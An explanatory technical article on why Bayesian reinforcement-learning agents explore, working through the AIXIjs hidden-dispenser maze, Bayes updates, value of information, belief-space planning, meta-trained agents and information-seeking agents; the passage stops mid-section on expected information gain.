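# Why Bayesian agents explore: hidden locations, noisy evidence and planning horizons

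## The agent, the maze and the hidden reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by acting. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. An agent that does not know its environment can either exploit, by doing what looks best given what it knows, or explore, by trying something whose result it cannot yet predict well. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to several accounts of how the environment might work and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to make the agent explore as much as it should, and a small maze can show why.

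The maze comes from AIXIjs, an open-source program that runs Bayesian agents in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, presents the program, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives a shorter survey and experiments. The maze is a square grid of wall tiles and free tiles. One free tile holds a dispenser. The agent starts in the top left corner and on each step moves up, down, left or right, or stands still. It then learns which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls and receives a reward: −1 on an empty tile, a larger penalty for bumping into a wall, and 100 when the dispenser releases a reward.

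On each step the agent spends on the dispenser's tile, the dispenser gives a payout with a fixed probability θ, the payout probability, and otherwise gives the same −1 as an empty tile. Nothing else distinguishes the tile from an empty one, so the agent can identify the dispenser only by receiving a payout. The agent starts with a complete map of the walls and knows both θ and that there is exactly one dispenser, but it does not know where the dispenser is.

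### Hypotheses and the mixture

A percept is an observation together with a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. The policy has to depend on the whole history, not just the agent's current position, because two agents on the same tile should act differently if only one has already searched the left half of the maze.

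A hypothesis, written ν, is one complete account of how the world responds to actions: for every history and next action it gives a probability to every percept. The literature uses "environment" and "model" for the same thing. In the maze each hypothesis is one possible dispenser location, with everything else held fixed. The set of hypotheses to which the agent gives any probability at all is its hypothesis class. Aslanides builds this class by going through the grid tile by tile, skipping the walls, and making one copy of the maze for each free tile with the dispenser placed there. A 10×10 maze therefore yields somewhat fewer than a hundred hypotheses. (The 2017 paper gives the size as N² for a grid of side N, a figure that counts the wall tiles too.)

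The agent gives each hypothesis a probability w, also called its weight. The weights are called the prior before an observation and the posterior after it. With a uniform prior, every free tile is equally likely to hold the reward at the start.

To predict what will happen next, the agent averages over its hypotheses. If ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to percept e, the overall prediction is

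ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e),

with the sum running over the whole class. This average is the mixture. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) includes the result that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, which is more useful than it sounds. It means that an uncertain agent can plan in the mixture by the same method it would use in a maze it knew perfectly. The mixture looks like a maze in which every free tile i might pay, with probability θw_i, and in which those chances shift each time the agent looks somewhere.

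### One fruitless visit

Bayes' rule gives the shift. After percept e, each weight becomes

w_ν × ν(e) / ξ(e).

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. Here, only the reward changes the weights. The agent already has the map, so every hypothesis predicts the same wall readings, and the ratio of the two probabilities for those readings is one.

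Suppose the agent steps on tile i and gets nothing. If the dispenser is at i, this had probability 1−θ. If the dispenser is anywhere else, it was certain. The mixture's probability for an empty visit is therefore w_i(1−θ) + (1−w_i), which simplifies to 1−θw_i. Dividing by it gives the two updates:

- the visited tile's weight w_i becomes w_i(1−θ)/(1−θw_i);
- every other weight w_j becomes w_j/(1−θw_i).

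The first fraction is smaller than w_i and the second is larger than w_j, so the tile the agent has just tried loses probability, and the other tiles gain it in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

Suppose there are four free tiles, each equally likely to hold the reward, and θ = 0.75. If the agent visits one and finds no reward, the divisor is 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.8125. The visited tile's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.077, and the probability of each of the other three rises from 0.25 to 0.308.

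| | Visited tile | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After no payout, θ = 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.308 |
| After no payout, θ = 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After a payout | 1 | 0 |

The agent's expected reward changes with its beliefs. Before the visit, the mixture gave each tile a 19% chance of yielding the hidden reward on a single step. Afterwards, the chance is about 6% for the tile under the agent and 23% for each untried tile. Counting the −1 for a step without the hidden reward, the expected reward is about 5 for another step on the same tile and about 22 for a step on an untried one. The agent therefore has a reason to move on, even though nobody has told it to explore.

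The second and third rows of the table show two kinds of falsification. When θ = 1, a dispenser always gives a reward, so an empty visit is impossible under hypothesis i, and the hypothesis's weight drops to zero. This is hard falsification. Bayes' rule cannot reverse it, because the rule updates a weight by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. When θ is below 1, an empty visit is unlikely under hypothesis i but still possible, so the weight falls but stays above zero. This is soft falsification. The agent may have to revisit the tile before it can be confident that the dispenser isn't there, since each empty visit lowers the weight further.

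A payout, by contrast, has probability zero under every hypothesis that puts the dispenser elsewhere, so one payout eliminates all of them, whatever the value of θ. The agent can be misled by noise only when it steps on the dispenser and receives nothing.

### The Bayes-optimal agent and AIXI

To choose actions, the agent needs both beliefs and a way to score policies. The usual score is a policy's value, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Under geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is a hundred steps away is worth about 37 now.

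The Bayes-optimal agent, written AIξ in the papers, follows the policy π that maximises V_ξ^π, the value of π when percepts come with the probabilities that the mixture ξ gives them. To find this policy, the calculation takes the best available action, averages over the percepts that might follow, takes the best action given each of those percepts, and so on into the future. Later choices in the calculation depend on percepts the agent has not yet received, so the agent takes into account what it will learn on the way, although its only goal is reward.

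AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent whose hypothesis class contains all computable environments, the widest class anyone knows how to specify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the combination of reinforcement learning with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts by weighing every computable explanation of the data. AIXI gives environment ν the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces ν. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so simpler environments get more prior weight. No computer can calculate K in general, so AIXI is a theoretical standard that cannot be run.

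The maze agent has the same design but a far smaller class of environments. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* analyses the single universal agent, but it also mentions a general version, in which the mixture runs over a chosen class of environments and each class has its own agent. The maze agent is of that kind. The choice of class matters because, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is in their class. This is a weak assumption for AIXI because its class is so large. The maze agent meets it by construction, since its map and θ are correct and the real location is always on its list, so a missing hypothesis cannot explain a bad search.

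### Two horizons

How far ahead the agent looks has two separate meanings, and both recur in the arguments about exploration.

The effective horizon comes from the discounting. Let Γ_t be the total discount weight on all rewards from step t onwards. For a small share ε, the effective horizon is the smallest number of steps H such that

Γ_(t+H) / Γ_t ≤ ε.

The effective horizon is how far ahead the agent has to look to take in all but a share ε of the total discount weight. Under geometric discounting, the share beyond H steps is γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon is 299 steps.

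The planning horizon, m, is the number of steps that a real agent's planner simulates. Computing power, rather than preference, determines m. Aslanides and his co-authors note that for most realistic choices of γ and ε, the effective horizon is much longer than any m they can feasibly compute. In the standard experiment m is 6, and the first six steps carry about 6% of the discounted weight, so the planner leaves out most of what counts toward value under the agent's own definition.

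### The standard experiment

The thesis and the 2017 paper use almost the same default set-up. The maze is 10×10 with a single dispenser at θ = 0.75, which the thesis places in a corner. In both works, the agent receives −1 for an empty tile and 100 when the dispenser releases a reward. The penalty for hitting a wall is −10 in the paper and apparently −5 in the thesis. The prior is uniform, the discount factor is 0.99, and the planning horizon is 6. Before each action, the agent simulates 600 possible futures. A run usually lasts 200 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

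The simulation method is Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through programs that play the board game Go. Exact planning would have to go through every sequence of actions and every percept that might follow each action. Five actions over six steps already make 15,625 sequences before any percept enters the count. Tree search samples from these futures in the following way:

1. The planner starts from the real history and the agent's real beliefs, and picks a first action to try.
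2. To produce a percept, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, then draws a percept from that hypothesis.
3. It updates the simulated beliefs on that percept, picks another action, and carries on to the planning horizon. Once a simulation leaves the sequences that earlier ones have covered, a simple default policy fills in the remaining actions.
4. It adds up the simulated reward, records it against the actions that led there, and restores the original beliefs.

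After 600 rounds, the agent takes whichever first action has the highest estimated value. Within the simulations, the planner chooses actions by how well they have scored so far, plus a bonus for those with few tries that is proportional to √(log T(h)/T(ha)). T(h) is the number of times the planner has reached the simulated history h, and T(ha) is the number of times it has tried action a from there. The bonus spreads the planner's effort over simulated futures, but it doesn't reward the agent for going anywhere new in the maze.

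Step 3 is important because a planner that left it out could not foresee that getting no reward on one tile makes the next tile more likely to hold the reward. Aslanides stresses that an agent planning under uncertainty should simulate changes in its own beliefs as well as changes in the world.

Each run records the agent's average reward per step and the percentage of reachable tiles it has visited. An agent that walked straight to the dispenser and stayed there would approach an average reward of 75. The percentage of tiles visited is a better fit for agents that aim to learn. In the thesis, every run of this standard experiment uses the same maze, so the spread across the 50 runs reflects chance in the dispenser and in the planner. It is little guide to how the agents would do in mazes with a different shape.

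### Why this hypothesis class

Only the dispenser's location varies within the class. This was a deliberate choice, and Aslanides lists two advantages of it that matter here. It gives the agent an incentive to explore, since at the start every empty tile has some probability of holding the dispenser. It also allows what he calls "soft" falsification, since the dispenser gives reward only sometimes and the agent may need several observations to rule out a tile. The 2017 paper adds that the incentive to explore lasts until the agent finds the dispenser, because the mixture puts more and more probability on tiles the agent has not visited. The four-tile example shows this on a small scale.

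Both are reasons for the design rather than measured results, though the options Aslanides rejected give the first some support. He also tried a class in which the agent knows where the dispenser is but not where it is itself. Wall readings have no noise, so a few steps were enough to rule out nearly every hypothesis. The agent soon knew its position and had nothing left to learn, and it did very badly if the dispenser was then beyond its planning horizon. Uncertainty over the whole layout would have been the most general choice, but even a 6×6 grid with only walls and empty tiles has 2³⁶ layouts, about 70 billion, which is far too many to list.

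One drawback of the chosen class is that it grows quickly once there is more than one dispenser. With 70 free tiles, two dispensers already make 2,415 hypotheses. Aslanides built a second model that treats the tiles independently and does not need a list of hypotheses.

### Four views

There are four main positions on what should drive the agent's search. The first is that maximising expected reward is enough, because a Bayes-optimal agent will explore whenever it expects to gain more reward by exploring than it gives up. The second is that information should itself be the goal, so a visit is valued by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty, whether or not the tile holds a reward. The third is that reward should remain the goal, but the agent also needs an explicit exploration rule. This position rests on Laurent Orseau's proof, reported in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), that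 no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior ends up acting optimally, even on average, in every computable environment. The fourth is that exploration should be limited, because some environments contain traps that an agent can never leave, and an agent that tries everything will eventually enter one.

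## The case that maximising expected reward is enough

People who hold this view agree that exploration matters, but they claim that expected reward already includes its value. An agent that visits an untried tile may get an immediate reward, and it also learns something that can improve its later choices. If it adds up both effects correctly, it will explore as much as is worthwhile given its beliefs. A separate exploration bonus would count the value of what it learns twice.

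### How probability moves during a long search

Suppose that a maze has L free tiles, each equally likely to hold the dispenser, and that the agent has stepped once on each of k tiles without a payout. By the same reasoning as for a single visit, each untried tile keeps a relative weight of 1 and each tried tile drops to 1−θ. The total is (L−k) + k(1−θ), which simplifies to L−kθ. Dividing by the total gives the probabilities:

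- each untried tile has probability 1/(L−kθ);
- each tried tile has probability (1−θ)/(L−kθ).

With 50 tiles and θ = 0.75, the search develops like this:

| Tiles tried without a payout | Each untried tile | Each tried tile | Expected reward for one step on an untried tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | – | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 2.8 |

An untried tile has four times the probability of a tried one at every stage, because the ratio 1/(1−θ) does not depend on k. If all 50 tiles fail once, which happens a quarter of the time, the agent returns to its initial beliefs, with every tile at 0.020.

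The agent also gives up almost no reward by searching this maze until it finds the dispenser. It loses 1 per step whether it walks or stands still on an empty tile, and it has a map, so it can avoid bumping into walls. This makes the maze a rather weak test of the view, since the difficult cases are those in which an agent has to give up reward to learn. If the starting tile gave a reward of 2 on every step, stepping onto an untried tile, worth 0.5 at the start, would be the worse choice judged by that step alone. The agent would leave only if it counted what a discovery would be worth later.

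### What a tile pays and what it teaches

A smaller example separates the two effects. The dispenser is equally likely to be on either of two tiles. A step on its tile always yields a reward of 1 (θ = 1), and a step on the other tile yields nothing and carries no penalty. The agent has ten steps and can switch tiles without losing time.

If the agent must write down all ten choices in advance, each step has a 0.5 chance of being on the right tile, so every plan earns 5 on average. If the agent can instead react to what happens, it can start by trying one tile. Half the time that tile has the reward, and the agent stays there and earns 10. The other half of the time the tile is empty, and the agent switches and earns 9, which makes the average 9.5.

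The first step earns 0.5 in both cases. The difference of 4.5 comes from the nine steps after it, on each of which the informed agent earns 1 instead of 0.5. This difference is the value of information, which is the expected reward gained by being able to use an observation to choose later actions. With n steps it is (n−1)/2, so it is zero when only one step is left and grows with the time the agent has to use what it learns.

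An agent that knew the location from the start would earn 10. An agent that has to find it earns 0.5 less, and no way of exploring can avoid that loss here.

The same split applies to the maze. A payout is worth 101 more than an empty step. It also shows the agent where to stand, which makes each later step worth about 75 on average instead of −1. Over the five steps left in a six-step plan, that knowledge is worth up to about 380 before discounting, nearly four times as much as the payout itself.

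### A signpost that pays nothing

In the two-tile example, the agent learns by doing something it would have done for the reward anyway. A signpost separates learning from collecting reward. Suppose there are L tiles, one of which always gives a reward of 1 per step, and T steps, with T at least as large as L. A signpost shows which tile gives the reward, but the agent takes s steps to reach and read it and gets no reward during those steps.

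An agent that ignores the signpost tries the tiles one by one. It may find the right one on the first try, wasting no steps, or on the last, wasting L−1. All of these are equally likely, so it wastes (L−1)/2 steps on average and earns T − (L−1)/2. An agent that reads the signpost first earns T − s. Reading is therefore worthwhile when

s < (L−1)/2.

With two tiles the right-hand side is only half a step, so even a signpost one step away isn't worth reading. The agent should make a detour of up to four steps with ten tiles, and up to 24 steps with 50. It gets no reward for reading or learning, but it will still read the signpost whenever doing so saves more steps than the detour adds. An agent that treated information as the goal might also read it when searching would take fewer steps.

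Reading the signpost has value only if it can change what the agent does. It would have no value if the signpost were wrong so often that the agent would ignore it.

This example also shows why a planner has to simulate changes in the agent's beliefs. With ten tiles, 20 steps and a signpost two steps away, reading the signpost first earns 18 and searching without it earns 15.5. But if a planner keeps the agent's current beliefs fixed throughout its simulations, every tile has a one-in-ten chance of giving a reward on every step, whatever the agent has read. The planner then values going straight to a tile at 20 × 0.1 = 2 and reading first at 18 × 0.1 = 1.8. It would reject the signpost however many steps of searching the signpost could save.

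The error is easy to miss in the maze. An agent with this faulty planner would still update its real beliefs after each empty tile, so it would move on to untried tiles and appear to explore sensibly. The fault would become visible only when the agent had to give up immediate reward in order to learn.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well.

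The proof is short. Let P(e) be the probability of learning e, and let U(a|e) be the expected utility of action a once the agent has learned e. An agent that acts without looking has to choose one action for all cases, and can expect

max over a of Σ P(e) U(a|e).

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each e, and can expect

Σ P(e) [max over a of U(a|e)].

If looking is free, an agent that looks before acting can expect at least as much reward as one that doesn't, because it can always take the action it would have taken anyway. It can expect more if something it might learn would make another action better. For example, with ten tiles and one step left, a free signpost raises the expected payout from 0.1 to 1.

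The result depends on several assumptions:

- Looking is free. It takes no time and costs no reward.
- The agent expects to update by Bayes' rule and then to take the best action. If it expects to misread the evidence, it may have good reason not to look.
- Looking leaves the agent's options and their payoffs as they were. Stepping on a trap breaks this assumption, because the agent finds out about the trap by losing the ability to leave.
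- The probabilities are the agent's own. Evidence can still mislead it in a particular case, and an observer with better information might expect the agent to end up worse off.

The theorem partly supports the view that reward is enough, because it shows that a reward maximiser never has a reason to avoid evidence it can get without losing reward. When gathering evidence does reduce reward, the difference between the two quantities is the most reward the agent should give up for it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever give up enough to find the truth. An agent that is nearly certain of something false will put a low value on the evidence that would correct it, and given its beliefs, it will be right to do so.

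### Planning over beliefs

To use the value of information, an agent has to calculate it for long sequences of actions. The standard method treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state it plans over.

A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent knows the model, well-understood algorithms can find the best policy. An agent that does not know the model can still turn its problem into a Markov decision process by treating each combination of physical state and belief as a single state. In the two-tile example, "standing on the left tile, beliefs 50–50" and "standing on the left tile, certain that the dispenser is on the right" are then different states, and an empty visit moves the agent from the first to the second. The enlarged problem has known rules because the agent knows how its beliefs will change after each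 possible observation, even if it does not know where the dispenser is.

Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, worked on adaptive control in this way in the 1950s, and J. J. Martin treated Markov decision processes with unknown probabilities in a book of 1967. Michael Duff's doctoral thesis of 2002 used the name Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, give the modern formulation. If h is the history so far and w_ν(h) is the resulting weight of hypothesis ν, then the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is

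Σ w_ν(h) ν(s′ | s, a).

(Their version has an integral because their hypotheses form a continuous range.) The reward stays the same as in the original problem. The policy with the highest expected reward in the enlarged problem is also the best policy for the original one, given the prior. This policy contains no exploration rule. Actions that lead to useful beliefs have high value for the same reason as actions that lead to a good position.

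The enlarged problem is difficult because of its size. In the maze, the agent's beliefs depend only on how many times it has visited each tile without a payout. A tile with n empty visits has a weight proportional to (1−θ)^n. Even with the counts capped at two, 50 tiles would allow 3⁵⁰ combinations, about 7 × 10²³. No planner can go through them all, so practical methods use sampling.

Guez and colleagues' method, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), is a tree search like the one in AIXIjs. The AIXIjs planner updates the simulated beliefs at every simulated step, whereas BAMCP draws one complete hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs at the start of each simulation and keeps it until the simulation ends, without applying Bayes' rule.

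This differs from planning with fixed beliefs because the search tree keeps separate statistics for each simulated history, and the simulations that reach a history contain each possible dispenser location in the right proportion. In the earlier four-tile maze with θ = 0.75, if 1,600 simulations begin by trying tile 1, on average 400 of them place the dispenser there. Of these, 300 produce a payout and 100 do not. The other 1,200 place the dispenser elsewhere and produce nothing. The branch "tile 1, no payout" therefore contains 1,300 simulations, of which 100, or 7.7%, have the dispenser on tile 1, and 400, or 30.8%, have it on each other tile. These are the same figures that Bayes' rule gave earlier, so the planner evaluates its next action on that branch under the correct beliefs.

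This saves considerable computation. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) compares one belief update for each real decision with many updates inside the simulations. With 600 simulations of six steps, the AIXIjs approach can need up to 3,600 updates of the whole mixture before each action.

Guez and colleagues also prove that, as the number of simulations grows, BAMCP's estimates converge to the value of the Bayes-optimal policy, to within a small error that the user chooses. They check this on bandit problems, which can be solved exactly. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payout rates.

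### Planners with and without a bonus

If reward is enough, a good planner with no exploration bonus should do at least as well as a method that adds one. Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with several other Bayesian methods on standard test problems. Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) plans with the average of its models and adds a reward for rarely visited states. SBOSS samples several models and combines them optimistically. BFS3 searches over future beliefs, as BAMCP does, but builds its tree differently. The table gives the mean total reward for each method at its best settings, with planning limited to between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step.

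| Method | Double-loop | Grid5 | Grid10 | Dearden's Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |

The bonus method does nearly as well as BAMCP on the easiest problem, but earns less than a third as much on Grid10 and Dearden's Maze. Guez and colleagues say that the early behaviour of bonus methods is very sensitive to the exact size of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

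But BFS3 has no reward bonus either, and it does about as badly as BEB on the two hardest problems, so leaving out the bonus does not explain the difference. The result supports the narrower claim that planning over beliefs can make a bonus unnecessary if the planner approximates the Bayes-optimal policy well in the time it has.

An experiment with AIXIjs is evidence against the claim that maximising expected reward is enough. Aslanides compared a reward-maximising agent with two entropy-seeking agents, which ignore reward and seek percepts to which their mixture assigns low probability. The dispenser was the only source of randomness in his maze, so once the entropy-seeking agents found it, they stayed there and collected the reward. Both earned considerably more reward on average than the reward-maximising agent. All three had the same prior, discount factor and six-step planning horizon.

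Aslanides had expected the reward maximiser's score to be an upper limit for Bayesian agents with that prior and hypothesis class. He considered whether entropy was easier for the planner to detect than reward, but the result was similar when he gave the reward maximiser 2,000 simulations per action. He thought a bug was unlikely because the agents' code differed in a single line, and he left the result unexplained.

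The result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. A Bayes-optimal agent earns the most reward on average over all the worlds in its prior, which here are mazes with the dispenser in each possible place. But every run used the same maze, and in any single maze another agent may happen to search in a luckier order. A fair test would draw the dispenser's location from the prior for each run. The agent's planner was also far from exact, so its policy was not the Bayes-optimal one. Still, anyone building such an agent has to use an approximate planner, and for them the result is a warning that an agent with the right goal can search worse than an agent with the wrong one.

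### Agents that learn to explore through training

Meta-learning can also produce a policy that explores for the sake of reward, without explicit beliefs or a planner. Researchers train one neural network on many related tasks. The network has a memory that lasts through each task, and training adjusts the network to increase its total reward.

Suppose someone trained a network on thousands of mazes, each with the dispenser in a random place. The network could not know the location in advance, so training would favour the policy with the highest average reward over all locations. By definition, that policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that matches the distribution of training tasks, which here is uniform.

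Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks reach the Bayes-optimal policy. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with two levers, all simple enough to solve exactly. Each task lasted 20 steps. For the bandits, they compared the trained network's reward with that of the Bayes-optimal policy, because several policies can be equally good. The difference was close to zero, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

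They also looked at how the networks worked internally. For each pair of agents, they trained a small network to translate one agent's internal states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent could reproduce the trained network's computations well. The trained network reproduced the Bayes-optimal agent's computations less reliably, probably because the trained networks stored details that an ideal agent would discard, such as the order of heads and tails.

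This is good evidence that reward alone can teach a network to explore nearly optimally, at least in small problems. A two-lever bandit has no walls, distances or position to track. Mikulik and colleagues note that their conclusion holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges on it, and that either condition may fail in harder tasks.

A trained agent of this kind also treats uncertainty as a Bayes-optimal agent does. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents consider only the average return and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. They give a 1.5% chance of a payout the same weight whether the figure reflects ignorance of the dispenser's location or the published odds of a lottery. The paper proposes changes to the training for designers who want more cautious agents.

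### Recent results with language models

More recent experiments use larger networks and harder tasks. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to choose actions in three-lever bandits and in small grids with holes and a hidden goal. They gave it no exploration bonus. Each task repeated for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it, so information from early episodes could help in later ones.

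A score of 0 means an agent did no better than random actions, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knows the answer. When a bandit task lasted 30 episodes on average, the trained agent scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true, scored 0.61. When tasks lasted only one episode on average, the trained agent's score fell to 0.04. It also fell to about zero when the agent's memory was very short. In the grids, the score fell from 0.67 to −0.05 as the average task shrank from 30 episodes to one. This fits the two-tile calculation, in which information has no value if there is no later step to use it on.

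One of Rentschler and Roberts's results fits the theory less well. They trained some agents to value only the reward of the current episode, which should remove the reason to learn for later ones. The score dropped to 0.41 in the grids, as expected, but hardly changed in the bandits. They suggest that the network's outputs vary in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, though they have not proved this. If they are right, an agent can explore without assigning any value to information, so exploratory behaviour alone does not show that it has learned to plan for what it will find out.

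The training method also limits what the experiment can show. The agents learned from records of random actions, and before each test the researchers filled their memory with more random experience, so random actions had already supplied much of the early exploration. Some agents in the grids never found the goal, and some spent long stretches walking into walls.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would give up reward now to do better later. They trained Qwen3-4B on games and a simulated shopping site. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote notes for itself after each failure. In their method, LaMer, the reward for an early attempt includes a discounted share of the rewards from later attempts. The comparison models learned from separate attempts, each with its own reward. The table compares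 LaMer with the best of the ordinary methods by the percentage of tasks solved by the first and by the third attempt.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, by third attempt | LaMer, by third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

MineSweeper and Webshop both hide information from the player, and in both the LaMer model does worse at first than models with ordinary training but much better by the end. An agent that stops to read a signpost would show the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer models tried a wider variety of action sequences than those models did.

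However, exploration probably does not explain all of the improvement. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the player can see everything from the start, and LaMer still gains 13.5 points between the first attempt and the third. When the model kept only the raw record of its earlier attempts and no notes, its Sokoban score fell to 34.8, below that of ordinary training. Some of the improvement must come from using past mistakes better, and the experiment does not separate this from looking for new information.

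Giving later attempts more weight did not always help either. MineSweeper scores were best when each attempt's rewards counted 90% as much as the previous attempt's, while scores on the other two tasks were best at around 60%.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) extends the idea with an option to give some attempts no reward of their own. Such an attempt can contribute only by improving later ones, which makes it a trained version of the signpost. The designer still decides which attempts are for exploring, so the agent does not work out for itself when learning is worthwhile.

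Neither Rentschler and Roberts nor Jiang and colleagues compare their agents with the Bayes-optimal policy. Their results therefore show that training for later reward can produce useful exploration in larger models, but not whether those models explore the right amount. Mikulik and colleagues found a close match with the Bayes-optimal policy, but only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

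## The case for making information the goal

All the agents discussed so far learn because learning helps them collect reward later, so someone has to decide what counts as reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau argued that AIXI is therefore not fully autonomous, and proposed an agent that needs no teacher. It predicts with a mixture and plans ahead as AIXI does, but its only goal is to explore its world as fully as it can.

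A small change to the design replaces reward with a utility, which the agent calculates from its own history and maximises. The result is the ordinary Bayes-optimal agent if this utility is the reward in the latest percept, and a knowledge-seeking agent if the utility measures what the agent has just learned.

### Reasons to drop the reward

The maze's rewards of 100 and −1 are arbitrary choices by its designers, and a knowledge-seeking agent ignores them. Aslanides notes that knowledge is an objective quantity given a hypothesis class and a prior. But the designer still decides what the agent will pursue by choosing the hypothesis class, because an agent can learn only about matters on which its hypotheses disagree.

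Agents that seek only information also face no conflict between exploring and exploiting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that they can concentrate entirely on exploration because they have nothing else to balance it against. They still need to plan, since they may have to choose between a little information nearby and a lot far away.

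The strongest argument is that an agent maximising reward can fail to learn about the alternatives to its own policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that a Bayesian agent with Solomonoff's prior eventually learns the value of its own policy, but does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Aslanides and colleagues show an example in a 20×20 maze with several dispensers, where the reward maximiser explored much of the maze but settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one.

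Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that an agent that seeks information learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in environments with randomness. They also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which makes sense if a trap leaves little to learn.

An agent can learn to predict correctly without eliminating every rival hypothesis. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can refute it by waiting, but another version with a later date will always remain.

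### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. For an agent with weights w it is

Ent(w) = −Σ w_ν log₂ w_ν,

and its unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability, and highest when all hypotheses are equally likely. Four equally likely tiles give 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the dispenser. Fifty tiles give about 5.6 bits.

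The information gain from a percept e is the fall in entropy that it causes:

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w|e),

where w|e stands for the weights after the update. In the four-tile example with θ = 0.75, a payout removes all 2 bits of uncertainty. An empty visit leaves the tiles at 0.077 and three times 0.308, which has an entropy of 1.85 bits, so the gain is only 0.15.

The agent must choose its action before it sees the percept, so it needs the expected gain. Under the mixture, a payout has probability 0.1875 and an empty visit has probability 0.8125, so it is 0.1875 × 2 + 0.8125 × 0.15, or about 0.49 bits.

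### Why information comes from disagreement

There is another way to write the expected gain, which shows where an agent should look for information. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another:

KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log₂ (ν(e)/ξ(e)),

with the sum running over percepts. It is zero when ν and ξ make the same predictions and positive otherwise. Aslanides derives the connection in full. The main steps are these:

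1. Averaging the gain over percepts gives Σ_e ξ(e) [Σ_ν w(ν|e) log₂ w(ν|e) − Σ_ν w_ν log₂ w_ν].
2. By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) w(ν|e) = w_ν ν(e). The first part therefore becomes Σ_ν w_ν Σ_e ν(e) log₂ w(ν|e).
3. The second part does not depend on e. Each hypothesis's probabilities sum to one, so it can also take the form Σ_ν w_ν Σ_e ν(e) log₂ w_ν.
4. Subtracting gives Σ_ν w_ν Σ_e ν(e) log₂ [w(ν|e)/w_ν].
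5. By Bayes' rule again, the ratio in the brackets equals ν(e)/ξ(e). What remains is

expected information gain = Σ_ν w_ν KL(ν‖ξ).

So the agent expects to learn most where its plausible hypotheses make predictions that differ from its overall prediction. If they all predict the same thing, it expects to learn nothing. In the four-tile example, the hypothesis that the dispenser is on the visited tile diverges from the overall prediction by 1.07 bits, and each of the others diverges by 0.30. Weighting these divergences by 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.49 bits again.

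The weights here are the agent's posterior just before the new percept arrives. The 2017 paper instead prints the posterior after that percept, which does not match the derivation in the thesis.

### What one visit can teach

Splitting the logarithm in the last formula gives a version that is easier to calculate:

expected information gain = Ent(ξ) − Σ_ν w_ν Ent(ν).

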